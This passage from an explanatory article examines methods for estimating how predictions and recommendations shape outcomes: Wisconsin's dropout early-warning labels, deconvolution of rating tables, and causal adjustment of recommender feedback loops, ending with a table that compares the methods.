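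The estimate also covers only part of the system's influence. Schools could see the score as well as the label, so a counsellor could have worked down a list sorted by score. Pupils just above and below the cut-off would then have got much the same help, and the comparison would show no effect even if the list had helped both groups. The comparison also leaves out pupils far from the cut-off, including those at the greatest risk.

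A small effect would be hard to explain because nobody knows what the label led schools to do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 paper, notes that the department neither told schools exactly how to act on the scores nor systematically recorded the help pupils received. The label may have changed nothing in some schools, or prompted help that didn't work.

The system's calibration errors can't supply this missing evidence. Its scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating, as we would expect if its warnings had led to effective help. But among white pupils with a graduation rate of 80%, the typical score was around 0.35. To account for that difference, the labels would have had to raise the graduation rate by about 45 percentage points, far more than any effect the study found at the cut-off. Most of the error more likely comes from a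 badly fitted model.

Randomized trials of other early-warning systems provide a rough comparison. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils, in which roughly half the schools were randomly assigned to adopt a system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in the schools with the system, but suspensions and low grade averages were no different. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that such systems can also reduce course failure. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar findings to the first. Neither trial followed pupils to graduation in Wisconsin, so they don't test the 4.8-point estimate, but they give little reason to expect a large effect.

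Even if the label did help pupils, predictions about individuals might have contributed little to that benefit. Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have raised graduation at least as much by choosing which pupils to help using only information about their schools and districts. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. They assume that help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If they are right, the individual scores would have raised graduation compared with offering no help, but by little or nothing compared with this simpler rule.

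### Working backwards from a table of ratings

Wisconsin at least kept its predictions, but public collections of film or product ratings typically don't show what the site recommended. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) try to estimate, from a single table of ratings by user and item, which ratings a recommender induced. The table has no dates or record of recommendations.

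They acknowledge that this is impossible without strong assumptions, since any rating could be the user's own choice or the recommender's doing. They therefore assume a particular kind of recommender, which suggests items similar to those a user has already rated highly. Some users accept the suggestions, their new ratings enter the table, and the recommender uses the larger table for its next suggestions. In simplified form,

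R_obs = R_true + α R_obs S.

R_obs is the observed table of ratings, R_true is what that table would have been without the recommender, S is the similarity between each pair of items, and α is the chance that a user accepts a suggestion.

Several more assumptions make the equation solvable. One is that the chance α is the same for everyone and in every round. Another is that the recommender doesn't much change a user's average rating or the overall size of an item's ratings. The last two are that the similarities come from users' true preferences and that the feedback is weak enough for its effects to shrink from round to round.

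The researchers then split the table into patterns with a standard technique called singular value decomposition. One pattern might be that the same people tend to like science fiction. Each pattern has a strength, σ, and under these assumptions the recommender leaves the patterns alone but strengthens them:

σ_obs = σ_true / (1 − α σ_true²).

If α is 1, a pattern with a true strength of 0.5 appears in the observed table with a strength of 0.67, which is a third higher. A weak pattern with a strength of 0.1 rises by only 1%. Solving the equation for the true strength gives

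σ_true = −1/(2α σ_obs) + √(1/(4α² σ_obs²) + 1/α).

Applying this to every pattern and putting the table back together gives an estimate of what the ratings would have been without the recommender. Sinha and colleagues call this process deconvolution.

To score individual ratings, the method plots each item's observed ratings against the deconvolved ones. Ratings that the recommender did not affect should lie close to a straight line, so the method fits a line that ignores outliers, then rotates and rescales the points around it. If a is a rating's adjusted deconvolved value and b its adjusted observed value, its score is √(a² − b²), or zero when b is at least as large as a. A higher score means the rating is more likely to have come from a recommendation.

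In simulations with 1,000 users and 100 items, the scores identified the recommended ratings well, and the overall score rose in line with the recommender's true effect. But the simulated recommender also suggested items by similarity, much as the method assumes.

### Does the score measure the recommender?

For real data, Sinha and colleagues calculated an overall score from the share of ratings that scored above zero. The table shows the results for collections where they knew something about what influenced users.

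| Ratings | Known influence | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Jester jokes, two collections | No recommender | 0.04 and 0.05 |
| MusicLab songs, download counts hidden | No recommender | 0.11 |
| MusicLab songs, download counts shown | Other users' choices | 0.15 |
| Netflix | Recommender | 0.27 |
| MovieLens, three collections | Recommender | 0.28 to 0.38 |

The order of the scores is encouraging, because the sites with recommenders scored highest and showing people how often others had downloaded a song raised the score. But the MusicLab users who saw no download counts still scored 0.11. That is close to the 0.12 for a collection of food reviews, so a score of this size is weak evidence that a site influenced anyone.

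The deconvolved table depends only on the observed table and on α, which the researchers set to 1 for every real collection, including those without a recommender. Two sites with identical ratings would therefore get identical scores, even if one had a powerful recommender and the other had none. The method in effect detects strong shared patterns, which common tastes can produce without a recommender. The researchers were surprised that beer and wine reviews scored higher than food reviews, and suggested that features such as a wine's age might shape many people's ratings. If so, the score partly measured shared taste.

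They also checked whether the scores of particular items were plausible. They expected television shows on Netflix to score low because viewers already follow them, and shows were concentrated among the lowest-scoring items. For 31 of 40 shows, the first season scored higher than the second, which fits the idea that people need a recommendation to start a show more than to continue it. These checks are sensible, but none compares the scores with a record of what Netflix recommended.

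Sinha and colleagues infer from Netflix's lower score that its recommender probably matched users' tastes better than MovieLens's did, but it could equally have had less influence. The datasets differed in other ways, such as the minimum number of ratings per item. The scores might help an analyst decide which items to investigate first, but they can't establish that a recommendation caused a particular rating.

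### Adjusting for what the recommender believed

With records from every round of recommendations, an analyst doesn't have to guess how the loop worked. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, describe the process as a repeating chain:

recommendations → ratings → inferred preferences → next recommendations

Users' true preferences affect their ratings in every round. The recommender can't see those preferences, so they affect its next choice only through what it has inferred from earlier ratings.

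In one example, a recommender has two users. One likes drama and horror films, and the other likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the recommender first shows both of them a drama, and both rate it highly. It infers that they like drama, shows them more of it, and gets more high ratings. Eventually it concludes that they have the same taste. Every rating it collected was accurate, but it never showed them the horror or science fiction films that would have revealed the difference.

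Their correction, which they call causal adjustment for feedback loops, uses inverse propensity scoring to train a model rather than to evaluate one. The propensity is the chance that the recommender would show an item, given what it had inferred by then. If that chance was 5% for a science fiction film, a rating of the film counts as 20 ratings. The few science fiction ratings then have enough weight to show that only one of the users likes the genre.

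The adjustment works because past ratings affect what the recommender shows next only through its inferences. Once we account for those inferences, the remaining variation in what users see is due to chance. If an editor also promoted certain films to certain users based on their recent searches, the adjustment would miss that influence.

Ordinary weighting also fails when a site never recommends the same film to a user twice, because a film already shown has no chance of being shown again. Krauth and colleagues deal with this by reusing the user's rating from the round when the site did show the film. For this to work, users must respond to a film the same way in every round, and one recommendation must not affect how they rate anything else in that round. Every film must also have had some chance of being recommended to every user at some point.

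Krauth and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. On one benchmark with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the average squared error was 2.00 without a correction, 1.90 with the best earlier correction and 1.82 with theirs. In two other simulated environments, their method also predicted ratings and ranked items better than an uncorrected recommender. A recommender that learned from randomly chosen items usually did even better.

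The results on similarity between users were mixed. In an environment based on MovieLens data, the correction made recommendations less alike. It made them more alike in a version of the environment that Chaney and colleagues had used to show that retraining makes users too similar, and so did training on random items. Feedback seems to have reduced similarity there, so the excess similarity must have had another source, such as the way the model represents users. Finding that users grow more alike when a recommender is retrained therefore isn't enough to show that feedback is the cause.

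The phrase "breaking feedback loops" can also overstate what the method does. The method corrects for the recommender's choice of which responses to collect. If years of comedies have changed Ana's taste, her ratings will reflect the new taste however the analyst weights them. Krauth and colleagues suggest letting preferences vary over time, but this would track the change without showing what caused it.

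Their model also assumes that users rate only the items the recommender shows them. It can therefore estimate how Ana would rate a film if she saw it, but not whether she would have found it on her own.

### What each method needs

The table compares these methods with one that uses sudden jumps in traffic to study Amazon's recommendations. The data can sometimes cast doubt on the assumptions in the third column but can't confirm them.

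| Method | Data needed | Untestable assumption | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing randomness in predictions | Features, predictions as issued, outcomes | Nothing else that affects the outcome explains why similar people got different predictions | The effect of predictions within the range that people received |
| A complex prediction function | Features, predictions as issued, outcomes | The features' direct effect is simpler than the prediction function, and predictions affect everyone equally | The effect of predictions, including those of a new model |
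| A cut-off between labels | Scores, cut-off, labels, outcomes | Without the label, outcomes would change smoothly at the cut-off | The effect of the label on people near the cut-off |
| Deconvolution of ratings | One table of ratings | The recommender strengthened shared tastes in the way the model describes | A rough score for how likely a recommendation is to lie behind each rating |
| Causal adjustment for feedback loops | Recommendations, their probabilities and ratings in every round | Past ratings affect recommendations only through the recorded inferences, and responses stay the same over time | How users would rate items if they saw them |
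| Sudden jumps in traffic | Visits to each product and clicks on its recommendations | Demand for the recommended product stays flat, and the extra visitors click like ordinary ones | The most that recommendations could have added to clicks |
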